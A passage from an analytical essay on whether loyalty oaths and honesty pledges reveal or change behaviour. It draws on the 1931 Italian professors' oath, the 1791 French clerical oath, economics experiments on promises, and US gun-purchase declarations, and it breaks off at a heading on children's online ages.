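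Ben Gold, president of the Fur and Leather Workers, had belonged to the Communist Party for 30 years before he publicly renounced his membership in August 1950, according to Time's *Labor* (1953). His non-Communist affidavit was dated 30 August, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. A jury convicted him of filing it falsely, but the Supreme Court later reversed the conviction, so he is not a proven false signer. In Documenting the American South's *Oral History Interview with John Russell* (1974), Russell, another official of the union, said that officials like himself had signed such affidavits for years.

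It is hard to say whether these resignations were a success for the law. Congress got what it wanted without removing an officer if he really broke with the party and stopped taking its instructions, but if he resigned only on paper, the affidavit concealed the problem. FIRE's *Dennis et al. v. United States* recounts a 1956 case in which prosecutors accused a group of unionists and others of this kind of deception, alleging that four union officials had only pretended to resign and had filed false affidavits between 1949 and 1955. Nobody can tell a real resignation from a sham one by reading the affidavits, because they would be identical.

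Supporters of compelled declarations argue that they make liars punishable. A union officer could not be imprisoned just for belonging to the party, but he could be for lying about it on a sworn form, so a perjury charge let prosecutors pursue people they otherwise couldn't. The argument has some force. The threat at least gave officers a reason to resign from the party before signing, as Gold did, and those who had to renounce it publicly may have suffered real consequences.

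Prosecutors could make little use of the perjury charge. The Labor Board refused to investigate whether affidavits were true and sent doubtful ones to the Department of Justice, which had received 55 by March 1952. To win a case, the government had to prove what an officer's relationship to a secretive organisation had been on one particular day. Greenwald called the perjury sanction "a sham" for its first four years. Attorney General J. Howard McGrath proposed that officers also swear that they had not been members during the previous twelve months. This would have stopped them from giving up membership and signing on the same day, and given investigators a year of conduct to examine.

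The law also punished the wrong party. The union needed access to the Labor Board, but only the officer who signed the affidavit risked prison. When suspected officers refused to tell a grand jury whether their affidavits were true, the Board ordered them to reaffirm what they had sworn, and the courts blocked the order. *Labor Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, quotes the appeal court's reasoning that Congress had set a criminal penalty for the officer and had not meant to deny the law's benefits to a union he had deceived. A union could therefore keep whatever it gained from a false affidavit. The Dennis case was still before the Supreme Court in 1966, and by then Congress had repealed the requirement.

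### Italian professors in 1931

The California committees and the prosecutors of union leaders had to guess at people's politics. The Italian government had much better information about its professors, because more than a hundred of them had signed the philosopher Benedetto Croce's 1925 manifesto against Fascism. Six years later, the government required professors to swear loyalty to the King and "the Fascist regime", to train citizens devoted to both country and regime, and to stay out of parties and associations incompatible with their duties. Anyone who refused would be dismissed. We can therefore compare what some professors said when they had little to gain with what they swore when their jobs were at stake.

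Almost all Italian professors swore the 1931 oath. The education minister, Balbino Giuliano, announced that only twelve of more than 1,200 had refused. Signori (2021), in *La svolta del 1931 negli atenei italiani*, puts the share who signed at 99 per cent and cites an estimate by a Fascist writer, Angelo Oliviero Olivetti, that only 2 per cent of professors were Fascists in 1928. Olivetti was campaigning for a purge and had good reason to understate the figure, and some professors no doubt joined or warmed to the party in the next three years. If his estimate was right and still held in 1931, about 25 of 1,250 professors were Fascists, and they still made up only 2 per cent of those who remained after the twelve refusers left. On these figures, the government could learn practically nothing from the oath about who supported it.

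The same pattern appears at individual universities. *L'Ateneo durante il regime fascista* (Guarnieri, 2024) observes that more professors at Florence than at Rome or Turin had signed Croce's manifesto, yet no Florentine professor refused the oath in 1931. Two of the manifesto's most distinguished signatories, the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita and the anatomist Giuseppe Levi, also swore. Levi was a militant anti-Fascist who thought signing "would be an intolerable humiliation". *To Sign or Not to Sign* (Goodstein, 2018) shows that both men looked for a way to avoid it. Levi-Civita wrote many drafts of a letter to his rector, looking for words that would let him swear without giving up his right to disagree, and finally wrote that mathematics was apolitical. Levi travelled to Rome, where the minister promised him that his freedom of thought would not be restricted.

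Levi gave in because the regime was prepared to take away his passport, his family would have suffered financially, and he did not want to abandon his laboratory and students. The students applauded when he explained his decision. He told Levi-Civita that the law would have failed if 50 more colleagues had protested as they had. This is the problem Kuran described, in which each person's submission makes resistance more conspicuous for the next. Opponents who might have refused together could not know how many they were.

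Many opponents were also advised to sign by people they respected. Scarantino's *Gli undici erano decine* relates that the Communist Party and the Catholic Church both regarded keeping a post as a way to resist the regime from within, and that Croce himself favoured signing. Pope Pius XI had condemned the separate oath that Fascist Party members took, but he told Catholic teachers that they could take this one with only the usual Catholic reservation about the rights of God and the Church, according to Time's *Italy Oath Explained*. To a Communist who followed his party's advice, a false oath served the cause, so strong convictions did not make it any harder for him to lie. A devout Catholic could swear without feeling that he had betrayed his faith.

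The few who refused had mixed motives and unusual circumstances. Fabio Luzzatto, a republican who taught agricultural law in Milan, thought it would be a lie to swear to something he didn't believe (Pomante, *«Sarebbe una menzogna giurare quello in cui non si crede»*). Others were defending their religious beliefs or the independence of scholarship. Nearly all were close to retirement and kept their pensions, but Edoardo Ruffini Avondo, who was younger, lost his livelihood. Gaetano De Sanctis, a historian who refused, remembered a colleague weeping as he explained that swearing would disgrace his life's work, but that he could not put his young children out on the street. It would be unfair to conclude that this man had less integrity than a colleague who could refuse and keep his pension.

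Officials invited professors at the Catholic University in Milan to take the oath but did not require it. At least four openly refused, and they suffered no immediate penalty. Four is too few to calculate a rate, but it is a third of the number of open refusals that the government admitted to across all the state universities.

The official count was also too low. The minister's report had twelve names, and a later communiqué dropped Luzzatto's for unclear reasons. Renzo De Felice, a biographer of Mussolini, listed 19 professors who left without swearing, some of whom had retired early or pleaded ill health. A newspaper report of March 1932 on Papers Past gives 1,132 professors as having sworn, 11 as having declined and 81 as temporarily absent. At least one absentee, Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, did not intend to come back and swear. He was teaching at the University of California and had his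 assignment extended each year until he wrote to his rector that he had not taken the Fascist oath and did not propose to. The geneticist Luigi Gorini, then a young assistant at Pavia, remembered about a hundred refusals. Scarantino warns that this was a rough figure and probably included refusals under later decrees, which extended the oath to junior lecturers and made party membership compulsory for university posts. Even a hundred refusals would be few compared with the number who swore, but the files contain hardly any trace of the young people who gave up before they had a university post.

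The government hardly needed the oath to find its opponents, because it still had the signatures on Croce's manifesto. Earlier in 1931, a committee had chosen Giuseppe Levi for the first Mussolini Prize in science, but the regime blocked the award because he was Jewish and had signed the manifesto. The philosopher Giovanni Gentile, who proposed the oath, told De Sanctis that he had designed it to let the manifesto's signatories retract without saying so. Signori describes the oath as a kind of plebiscite in which irreconcilable opponents would leave, former opponents could rehabilitate themselves, and the lukewarm would have to declare their position. Gentile announced afterwards that there were no opponents left. Those who had sworn knew privately that this was untrue, and Signori stresses that it remains difficult to distinguish the convinced Fascists among them from the reluctant and the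 opportunists.

### French priests in 1791

The clerical oath of the French Revolution is the main counterexample. In July 1790 the National Assembly passed the Civil Constitution of the Clergy, which reorganised the Catholic Church in France. Voters would elect priests and bishops, the state would pay them, and the Pope would lose his say in their appointment. That November the Assembly ordered serving clergy to swear to be faithful to the nation, the law and the King and to uphold the constitution, which now included these changes to the Church. A priest who refused lost his post.

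In *Religion, Revolution, and Regional Culture in Eighteenth-Century France* (1986), the historian Timothy Tackett collected figures from across the country and found that slightly more than half of the parish clergy took the oath, but only seven bishops did. More than nine in ten parish priests swore in the Var, on the Mediterranean coast, compared with fewer than one in ten in the Bas-Rhin, in Alsace. Acceptance was high around Paris, in much of the centre and in the south-east, while most priests refused in Brittany and other parts of the west, in the far north and along the eastern border.

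Refusal here was a real indication of what priests believed. The oath required a priest to say he would uphold a law that let voters give him spiritual authority over a parish, which he could hardly accept if he thought only the Church could do that. He usually had to swear in church after Sunday Mass, before God and the parishioners whose confessions he heard. If he didn't mean it, he was committing perjury in circumstances he had spent his life teaching others to take seriously. The oath was therefore hard to take falsely for the very priests whose belief the Assembly regarded as an obstacle.

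The Pope's position may also help explain why devout Catholics refused in large numbers in France but signed almost unanimously in Italy. Pius VI condemned the Civil Constitution in the spring of 1791, after most priests had made their choice, and some who had sworn then retracted. A devout French priest who swore after that was defying the Pope, while a devout Italian professor who swore in 1931 was following papal advice. Another reason is that in much of western France most priests refused, whereas an Italian professor who refused expected to be almost alone.

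Tackett's figures also show that the choice depended heavily on the community. Some villagers, often women, threatened priests who were about to swear, while crowds in other places threatened priests who refused. The local pattern reflected lay opinion as well as the clergy's own views, and it closely matches maps of church attendance in the twentieth century. The private theology of individual priests would not easily explain, on its own, why the same districts were devout 150 years later.

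For this reason the oath was much better at identifying devout regions than devout priests. In the Bas-Rhin, where nearly everyone refused, a priest who refused might have been deeply convinced or just frightened of his parishioners. A priest who swore there was going against both his colleagues and his congregation, so he probably believed in the Revolution or badly wanted to keep his income. In the Var, where nearly everyone swore, a refusal was much stronger evidence of the priest's own views. An official in Paris who read every refusal as personal hostility would have made serious mistakes.

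Many priests tried to avoid the choice by swearing with a reservation, such as promising to obey the constitution except in spiritual matters. The Assembly insisted on the plain oath, although some local officials accepted the qualified version. A priest who made such a reservation had explained what he would and wouldn't do, and he was no obvious danger to the state. By treating him as a refuser, the Assembly ignored this useful information and grouped him with men who wanted the Revolution to fail. In August 1792 the Assembly's successor ordered priests who had refused the oath to leave the country, which made enemies of many who might have stayed neutral.

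Refusal did not show that a priest was dishonest or would make a bad pastor. If anything, a man who gave up his house and income over a point of doctrine had shown some integrity. Ellsworth thought much the same of people who refused religious tests. The oath could sort priests by their view of the Church because so many of them cared more about that view than about their posts.

### Applicants who stayed away

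Defenders of loyalty oaths can reasonably reply that most of these counts cover only people who already had a post when the demand arrived, while an oath's main effect may be to deter people from applying. A Communist who saw the California contract and looked for a job elsewhere would not appear in any committee report. He would also have had no reason to announce his decision, whereas scholars who stayed away in protest told the newspapers. Four Harvard professors, for example, publicly turned down summer teaching in California over the Regents' actions. The visible record must therefore overrepresent honest refusers relative to the people the oath was meant to keep out.

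Nobody can measure how many Communists the oath deterred from taking university jobs by counting signatures or dismissals, and it would be wrong to assume that there were none. But the oath's effect should be compared with that of the policy already in place. The Regents had declared in 1940, when they dismissed a Communist teaching assistant, that party members could not belong to the faculty. Anyone deterred by that policy would have stayed away without the oath. The oath would have kept out only those additional Communists who were willing to defy the ban but unwilling to sign a false statement to get a job. There may have been some, but a person prepared to hide his membership from his employer for years seems unlikely to be deterred by having to sign an oath.

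An oath can also affect people who sign it and stay. A signer who has denied being a Communist may worry that certain petitions, meetings or reading lists could make his denial look false, and the safest course is to avoid them. His employer would see no resignation or refusal, and might well take his silence as a sign that the oath had worked.

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens looked for this sort of caution in *The Academic Mind* (1958). In 1955 their interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges, all of whom still had their jobs. About 9 per cent said they had toned down something they had recently written for fear of controversy, and a larger share worried about how students or others might report their political views. Teachers who were more tolerant of unorthodox opinions tended to worry more. Most of those who worried had presumably never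 belonged to a subversive group, so the fear reached well beyond the people the investigations targeted.

The survey does not show how much of this fear came from oaths. Some colleges had none, and teachers everywhere were reading about congressional hearings, informers and dismissals. The 9 per cent is probably an underestimate, because teachers had to admit their own timidity to a stranger. Still, Lazarsfeld and Thielens give us reason to doubt the defenders' assumption that unseen deterrence works mainly on the guilty. A cautious teacher with a clean record had more to lose from a misunderstanding than a committed Communist who had already decided to lie, and was more likely to change what he taught.

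## Experiments on promises and honesty oaths

Historians cannot say how the people who signed the California or Italian oaths would have behaved if nobody had asked them to sign. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by putting people where they can gain by cheating, recording who makes a promise, and watching what each person does. If they decide at random who gets the chance to promise, they can also tell a binding effect from a selection effect, because the groups with and without that chance start out alike.

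Some of the clearest evidence that a promise can reveal intentions comes from a Dutch television show. At the end of each game, two contestants gave short speeches and then played a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can win more by betraying the other. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, found that 40 per cent of players volunteered a promise to cooperate, and that these players were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who didn't volunteer one.

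An earlier paper by the same economists, *A Public Dilemma* (2006), put the overall rate of cooperation at 40 per cent. If both papers describe roughly the same contestants, about 70 per cent of those who volunteered a promise cooperated, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 contestants, 28 of the 40 cooperators and 12 of the 60 defectors would have volunteered a promise. That is 70 per cent of cooperators and 20 per cent of defectors, the kind of difference that makes a signature useful in the signing model.

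When contestants didn't volunteer a promise, the presenter sometimes asked them for one. The promises they gave in reply didn't predict whether they cooperated. Belot and colleagues suggest that people don't want to volunteer a lie but may not mind lying if they feel compelled to. The presenter was also asking the people least likely to keep a promise, since on the rough figures above, only a fifth of those who hadn't volunteered one were going to cooperate.

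### Asking for a promise

Most pledges come ready-made, and the signer adds only a name. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) compared a ready-made promise with promises that people wrote themselves. In their game, the first player could end the game with $5 for each player or trust the second player. A trusted player could keep $14 and leave the first player with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 unless the die came up one.

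Before the first player decided, the second could send a message. Of 42 second players who could write whatever they liked, 24 (57 per cent) made a promise. Another 48 could send either a blank sheet or one with a ready-made promise to roll, and 41 (85 per cent) sent the promise. Players kept 75 per cent of the promises in their own words and 61 per cent of the ready-made ones, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. The gap in first players' trust was much larger, with 92 per cent trusting after a promise in the second player's own words and 56 per cent after a ready-made one. Trust was also 56 per cent when no message was possible.

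They were right to treat the ready-made promise as weak evidence, because 16 of the 20 players who chose to betray had sent it, as had 25 of the 28 who cooperated. Among players who wrote their own messages, six of the 14 betrayers had promised, compared with 18 of the 28 cooperators. The comparison is imperfect because the written instructions for the ready-made promise said that it wasn't binding, whereas the other group usually learned this only when somebody asked.

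In both studies an outsider had prompted the promise. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) tested whether a promise has more effect when the person relying on it asks for it. They ran the same game in Amsterdam with the same amounts in euros. In 31 pairs, only the second player could send a message. In 84 others, the first player wrote first and could ask for a promise. Of these first players, 61 did so, either directly or by asking their partner to cooperate.

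Of the 61 players who received such a request, 58 (95 per cent) made the promise, compared with 70 per cent of players whose partners had no way to ask. Players kept 50 per cent of requested promises and 51 per cent of volunteered ones, so a request didn't make people feel excused from keeping their word, contrary to what Belot and her co-authors had suspected. But it made the promise useless for screening, because 29 of the 31 people who received a request and then chose betrayal had promised to cooperate.

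First players nevertheless trusted 86 per cent of the promises they had asked for, but only 67 per cent of those they received when they couldn't ask. Those who asked may have been more trusting to begin with, since sceptics tended not to ask. Half the promises were false and the die sometimes went against them, so a first player who relied on a requested promise could expect an average of €5, the same as he would have got by trusting no one.

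These results bear on a disagreement about why people keep promises. Charness and Dufwenberg favour guilt aversion, the theory that people feel bad about letting someone down in proportion to what they think that person expects. If they are right, people should feel little guilt about breaking a ready-made promise that nobody believes. In their experiment, ready-made promises barely changed expectations. First players guessed that about half of the second players would cooperate, whether they had received a ready-made promise or a blank sheet.

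Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested this by giving some players a new partner after the messages, one whose expectations might rest on someone else's promise. He found that changes in expectations couldn't account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. If he is right, even an official form that everyone regards as a formality could make people somewhat reluctant to lie on it. Charness and Dufwenberg conceded that this preference and guilt aversion probably both play a part. The balance matters for pledges because an employer who relies on guilt aversion needs to take the pledge seriously and let signers see that he does.

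### Compulsory and paid promises

A much larger experiment found that compulsory promises raised cooperation the most. For the working paper *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) recruited 3,003 Americans online and arranged them in chains of five. Each player could take money and end the game, or pass. Taking earned the first player 10 points, the second 20, and so on up to 50 for the fifth, and everybody else got 5. If all five passed, each received 30. The fifth player therefore gave up 20 points, worth £1, by passing.

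In some chains, players exchanged no messages. In the others, every player after the first could message the player before them, with rules that varied across three groups. The first group had to send either "I promise to Pass" or "I promise to Take". The second could send either promise or stay silent. The third had the same options as the second but paid five points (25 pence) to send a promise.

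Without messages, 61 per cent of players passed. Compulsory promises raised this to 69 per cent and doubled the share of chains in which everyone passed, from 7.2 to 14.6 per cent. The pass rate was 64 per cent when promises were voluntary and 60 per cent when they cost money, neither significantly different from the rate without messages. Players kept their promises to pass at almost the same rate under every rule: 78 per cent when promising was compulsory, 81 per cent when it was voluntary and 82 per cent when it cost money.

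The other players could learn more from a promise when it was voluntary, even though players broke their promises at similar rates under both rules. The three groups behaved differently overall, so people who promised have to be compared with their own group. Among the players whose promises can be matched with their conduct, 31 per cent took the money under the compulsory rule, compared with 22 per cent of those who had promised not to. Under the voluntary rule, 36 per cent of all players took the money, compared with 19 per cent of those who had promised not to.

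The table compares these results with those of the two smaller experiments. A defector here is anyone who betrayed a partner or took the money. The last two columns are calculated from each study's counts and correspond to U and T in the signing model, the shares of untrustworthy and trustworthy people who sign.

| Experiment and type of promise | Promised | Kept the promise | Defectors who had promised | Cooperators who had promised |
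|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg: own words | 57% | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| Charness and Dufwenberg: ready-made | 85% | 61% | 80% | 89% |
| Ismayilov and Potters: partner could not ask | 70% | 57% | 60% | 80% |
| Ismayilov and Potters: partner asked | 95% | 50% | 94% | 97% |
| Casal and colleagues: compulsory | 81% | 78% | 59% | 93% |
| Casal and colleagues: voluntary | 60% | 81% | 34% | 79% |
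| Casal and colleagues: paid | 27% | 82% | 11% | 37% |

In each experiment, asking for or requiring a promise led more defectors as well as more cooperators to make one, and the relative gap between the two groups narrowed. The fee had the opposite effect. Only 11 per cent of defectors paid to make a false promise, but 63 per cent of cooperators also made no promise, many of them presumably to save 25 pence rather than as a matter of conscience. Treating silence as a warning would have been wrong about half the time, since 52 per cent of the silent players in this group went on to pass.

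Defectors also had less to lose by admitting their plans under this experiment's compulsory promise than they would under most compelled declarations. Of the 141 players who took the money, 58 (41 per cent) had said in advance that they would. They risked losing, at most, the cooperation of the player before them. A job applicant who admitted planning to steal would lose the job, so an employer should expect far fewer than 41 per cent of dishonest applicants to admit it.

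### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measured different things. Belot and her co-authors tested whether promisers behaved better than non-promisers, while Casal and colleagues mainly tested whether a rule about promising raised cooperation in the whole group. A compulsory promise can improve everyone's conduct a little while making it harder to tell who is trustworthy, which is roughly what Casal and colleagues found.

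The studies also differed in whom they asked for a promise. The television presenter asked contestants who had already passed up a chance to make one. In the Amsterdam experiment, the request came before the second player had written anything, so the group still included people who would have volunteered a promise. It therefore isn't surprising that elicited promises looked worse on television.

Casal and his co-authors suggest that players may have taken the compulsory promise as a sign that passing was the proper thing to do. They also think that having to state a position kept players from being vague about their intentions, so taking the money afterwards meant contradicting themselves. They hadn't predicted the result, so these are explanations after the fact.

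Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. In Amsterdam, 44 per cent of second players cooperated when their partner could write first and 50 per cent when the partner couldn't. Ismayilov and Potters calculated that a difference of that size would need about 758 observations to be statistically significant, and they had 114. Their study can rule out a very large effect of asking, but not a moderate one in either direction.

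These comparisons between promisers and non-promisers don't show that promising changed anyone's behaviour, because cooperative people may promise more often. The best evidence that promising changes behaviour is an experiment in which nearly everyone had a reason to promise. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) offered American online workers a choice between 5 cents with no conditions and 15 cents if they promised to give 5 cents back later. A dishonest worker would take the 15 cents and keep it all.

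Between 84 and 88 per cent of the workers made the promise, and about 95 per cent of those kept it. In another group, the experimenters asked for the money back without using the word "promise", and 74 per cent of those who took the larger sum returned it. When workers had made no commitment and could choose whether to give money back, 33 per cent did. The experimenters had assigned workers to these groups at random, and fairly similar shares of each group had accepted the larger sum, so the difference between 33 and 95 per cent must be largely a binding effect. Across all versions of the experiment, which had 4,453 participants, the lowest rate of promise-keeping was 61 per cent.

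Other people didn't expect this. Woike and Kanngiesser asked a separate group to estimate what share of promisers had paid, and the average guess was 58 per cent. Anyone who distrusted every promise would have been badly wrong about these workers.

About one worker in seven refused to promise and accepted less money. Most of those who gave a reason wanted the simpler option or hoped to avoid unwelcome consequences, and some said they didn't want to make a commitment. The promise was only to return 5 cents, and it didn't require anyone to deny a faith or give up academic freedom. If such a small promise can put off that many people, a safety pledge with open-ended duties will probably put off some who would have fulfilled those duties.

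### Honesty oaths

In an honesty oath, people commit to telling the truth before they have a chance to lie. The largest study so far, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. The experimenters knew everyone's actual earnings, so they could measure any underreporting.

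People who took no oath reported 82.3 per cent of their income on average, compared with 86.2 per cent for those who took one. Ten of the 21 oaths produced statistically significant improvements of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In the most successful one, participants declared that they would be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". That oath reduced the share who lied at all from 31.3 to 18.5 per cent.

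Oaths with specific wording did better than appeals to virtue. An oath that told participants misreporting was forbidden came second, while those that mentioned earning the trust of fellow citizens, showing empathy or being an honest person made little difference. However, after correcting for the number of comparisons, Zickfeld and colleagues could not show that any of the 20 special oaths beat their plain baseline oath. The 44 researchers who chose the oaths also failed to predict which would work best.

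Part of the improvement may have come from the information in the oath rather than from the commitment. The oath, in which people swore that they understood misreporting was forbidden, also told them about the rule, and a notice might have done that just as well. The experiment had no group that read the same words without taking the oath, so it can't separate the two effects.

The content of an oath can matter more than the act of swearing it. In *Cooperation under oath*, Vaz and Shogren (2023) asked players in a prisoner's dilemma to take an oath "to help others at all times", and those who swore it cooperated more. Among players who moved second, the number who would betray their partner whatever the partner did fell by 60 per cent. An oath to tell the truth had no effect in the same game, perhaps because betraying a partner doesn't involve lying. Similarly, a company that promises to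 be transparent has not promised to be careful. In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) found that an oath halved the number of falsehoods when the setting drew attention to lying, but had a weaker effect in neutral conditions.

### Committed and hesitant liars

An employer or government that uses a pledge to keep out bad actors cares less about the average person than about the worst one. In *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) examined which liars respond to an oath. At the University of Strasbourg, they invited people one at a time to sign a form swearing on their honour to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Signing was optional and did not affect pay. Participants then did a task, declared their earnings and paid a 35 per cent tax, which went to the World Wide Fund for Nature.

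All but one of the people who received the form signed it. Jacquemet and his co-authors wanted this, because they were studying the effect of the oath and self-selection would have confounded it. The high signing rate also made the signature useless for screening. Of the 66 people in the oath group, 11 declared less than a tenth of their income, so at least ten people swore to tell the truth and then evaded nearly all their tax.

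With the oath, the share who declared everything rose from 25.4 to 50 per cent, and the share who declared between a tenth and nine-tenths fell from 49.2 to 31.8 per cent. The share of near-total evaders barely changed, from 20.6 to 16.7 per cent, and those who still lied partially were no more honest than before. The people who responded to the oath seem to have gone straight from partial lying to complete honesty.

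Jacquemet and his co-authors think that partial liars are undecided, and that the oath makes up their minds for them. Without the oath, people who declared part of their income took a median of 85 seconds to decide, while those who declared nothing took 21. In a second experiment with repeated declarations, partial liars were the ones who kept changing their answers, and the oath mainly reduced the number of people who did so. The economists concluded that an oath is unlikely to change anyone who clearly prefers to lie for profit, and that policy-makers may need financial incentives as well.

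The Strasbourg experiment had only 13 near-total evaders without the oath and 11 with it, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on them. The larger study suggests that there is one. In the group without an oath, 9.4 per cent of people reported no income, compared with about 7 per cent of all those who took an oath and 4.8 per cent of those who took the most effective one. Taking an oath evidently persuaded some people not to lie as much as possible. But if the groups were otherwise alike, roughly three-quarters of the people who would have reported nothing without an oath still reported nothing after taking one.

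An oath helps a tax office whenever it makes someone who was unsure about cheating act honestly, but it doesn't help a laboratory exclude one dangerous employee if it only improves the conduct of 50 colleagues who were never a danger.

Oaths can still screen if enough people decline them. Jacquemet and his co-authors cite research by Koessler, Torgler and colleagues in which a promise sorted people when relatively few agreed to it. An organisation therefore has to choose to some extent between using a mild text, which nearly everybody will sign, to try to bind people and using a demanding one, which many will refuse, to try to sort them.

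### Exams and the retracted study

Honesty declarations have done worse in some settings outside the laboratory. Zickfeld and colleagues describe field studies on tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud as having mixed or null results. In one field experiment, the economist Tobias Cagala and his colleagues had university students sign a no-cheating declaration before an exam, and those who signed copied from their neighbours more than those who didn't. One possible reason is that the request made cheating seem more common than students had supposed. In later laboratory and online experiments, Cagala and another group of colleagues found that asking people to sign such a declaration did not affect how truthful they were.

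In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top, before giving any information, than if they signed at the bottom. A large attempt to reproduce this well-known finding failed. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in one of its experiments, which used mileage reports to a car insurer.

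Jacquemet and his co-authors cited the 2012 paper to explain why their participants swore the oath first. Their main comparison doesn't depend on that paper, because they compared people who had sworn an oath with people who hadn't, and didn't test where on a form to sign. Mazar and Ariely also helped to design the 21-oath study, but Zickfeld alone curated and analysed its data. That study compared an oath taken just before people reported their income with one taken before they earned it. The later oath did better (87.4 against 85.0 per cent), but both came before the chance to lie, so the result doesn't support the claim about signing at the top.

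Besides the retraction, possible publication bias is a reason to be wary of older results. Zickfeld and his co-authors cite an analysis that pooled 124 measurements of the effect of oaths, pledges and honour codes. It found a modest average improvement, but also signs that researchers had been more likely to publish successes. Correcting for this could halve the effect.

### Small stakes and ordinary participants

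In nearly all of these experiments, people had little to gain by lying. Participants in the 21-oath study evaded £737.96 in tax, or 14.2 per cent of what they owed, which implies that the average person owed about 24 pence. Many people will give up 24 pence to feel honest, but that doesn't show they would give up a career or a share in a billion-pound company.

The evidence on whether higher stakes weaken promises is mixed. When Woike and Kanngiesser raised all the sums tenfold, so that keeping a promise cost $1 instead of 10 cents, the share who kept it fell from 98 to 89 per cent. They also cite *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012), a study of a game show with average stakes of over $20,000, and report that the size of the stake did not affect how often contestants kept their promises. The game show result is reassuring about ordinary people who face a large temptation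 once, on television, with their friends watching, but it is weaker evidence about someone who can expect to break a promise in private.

Recruitment is a bigger problem than the size of the payments. Casal and his co-authors accepted only people with approval ratings of 90 per cent or more on the recruitment website, which excluded anyone whose work had often displeased clients. Somebody who intends to steal a company's secrets or help a faction seize power is unlikely to be in a sample of people who play short games for a pound or two. Even if a few were, their behaviour would not show in the average. The closest match in these experiments is the group who lied as much as they could, and an oath did not sway most of them.

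The experimenter also permits betrayal, the players know the rules, and the victim is a stranger who loses a few pounds. People who are ruthless in that setting may be dependable at work, or the reverse. The experiments therefore show how people treat a promise in a game, but give only indirect evidence of how signing relates to traits that matter to an employer.

These experiments give even less evidence about companies. None of them involved an organisation in which one person signed and others acted. The executive who signs a safety pledge may leave before the company has to keep it, and the board that breaks it may feel no guilt about a promise someone else made. But most of these games were anonymous and brief, so players had little reputation to protect. Laboratory results could therefore overstate how much guilt affects companies and miss most of the effect of embarrassment.

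Companies also have more control over wording than participants who received a ready-made text. *Malleable Lies*, a study of the same television game show that van den Assem and colleagues examined, started from the idea that people who plan to defect but dislike lying prefer statements they can later defend as true. Contestants who made conditional statements, or only implied that they would cooperate, were less likely to cooperate than those who said so plainly. A condition in a company's pledge is harder to interpret, because lawyers will also tell a firm that intends to keep its word not to promise too much.

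## Declarations that can be checked against records

Experimenters can count liars because they know what each participant earned. Historians of loyalty oaths have no such record, but some everyday declarations can be checked against records kept by someone other than the signer, which makes it possible to count false signers. For example, an American who buys a gun signs a statement that he has no felony conviction, and the FBI can look up his convictions.

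A statement that conflicts with the record isn't necessarily a lie, because the signer may have believed it or the record may be wrong. Like the loyalty-oath figures, the counts also leave out anyone who read the question and decided not to sign, so they can't show what share of ineligible people were willing to sign.

### Gun buyers in the United States

Anyone who buys a gun from a licensed American dealer must sign the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) Form 4473, certifying that no law bars them from having a gun. The maximum penalty for lying on the form is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *In triplicate, please* (2018). After the buyer signs, the dealer contacts the FBI or a state agency, which checks the buyer's details against criminal and other records.

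In 2021 these agencies received about 22.4 million applications for gun purchases and permits and denied about 371,000 of them, or 1.7 per cent, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (2025). The average denial rate since 1994 is 1.5 per cent.

Not all of these people had signed falsely. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) lists 116,587 denials by the FBI itself in 2023. The FBI received 22,615 challenges to denials that year and reversed its decision in 6,263 cases. In about a quarter of the reversals, fingerprints showed that the buyer was not the person in the criminal record. In others, a state's record was incomplete. People with a good case are more likely to challenge a denial, so the error rate among all denials is probably much lower than among the challenges. ATF looked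 at 9,009 cases that met its criteria for investigation and found only 231 people who were not barred.

A buyer who is correctly denied may still have made an honest mistake, since they might think an old conviction no longer counts. State prosecutors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, that it was hard to prove buyers knew they were prohibited from buying.

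Federal prosecutors rarely charge buyers who fail the background check. The GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018) reports that the FBI's checks led to 112,090 denials in the 2017 fiscal year. ATF sent 12,710 of these to its field offices for investigation, and by June 2018 prosecutors had taken up 12. A denied buyer therefore had about one chance in 9,300 of facing a federal prosecution. If all 12 cases had ended in the maximum sentence, the expected punishment for a denied buyer would have been about nine hours in prison and a $27 fine. The figures for 2023 are similar. Of the 9,009 cases sent to field offices, 14 had led to indictments and five to convictions by the end of the year. Only three of the convictions were for making a false statement to a dealer.

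Prosecutors told the GAO that these cases can take a lot of work and may do little for public safety compared with other cases involving gun violence, so ATF generally refers only those with aggravating features, such as a violent felony. This is reasonable, since in most cases the buyer left the shop without a gun. But the low numbers reflect priorities as well as the difficulty of proof. Ten of the 13 states that the auditors asked said they did not investigate or prosecute denials, while one that did reported about 1,900 referrals and 470 convictions in 2017.

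The signature does very little of the screening here. Barred buyers who reached the background check had generally already certified that they were eligible, and the record stopped them. Federal law lets a dealer hand over the gun if three business days pass without a denial, so when the record is late, the signature is the only screen left. In 2023 the FBI sent ATF 3,139 late denials in which a barred buyer might already have had the gun.

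### Children's ages online

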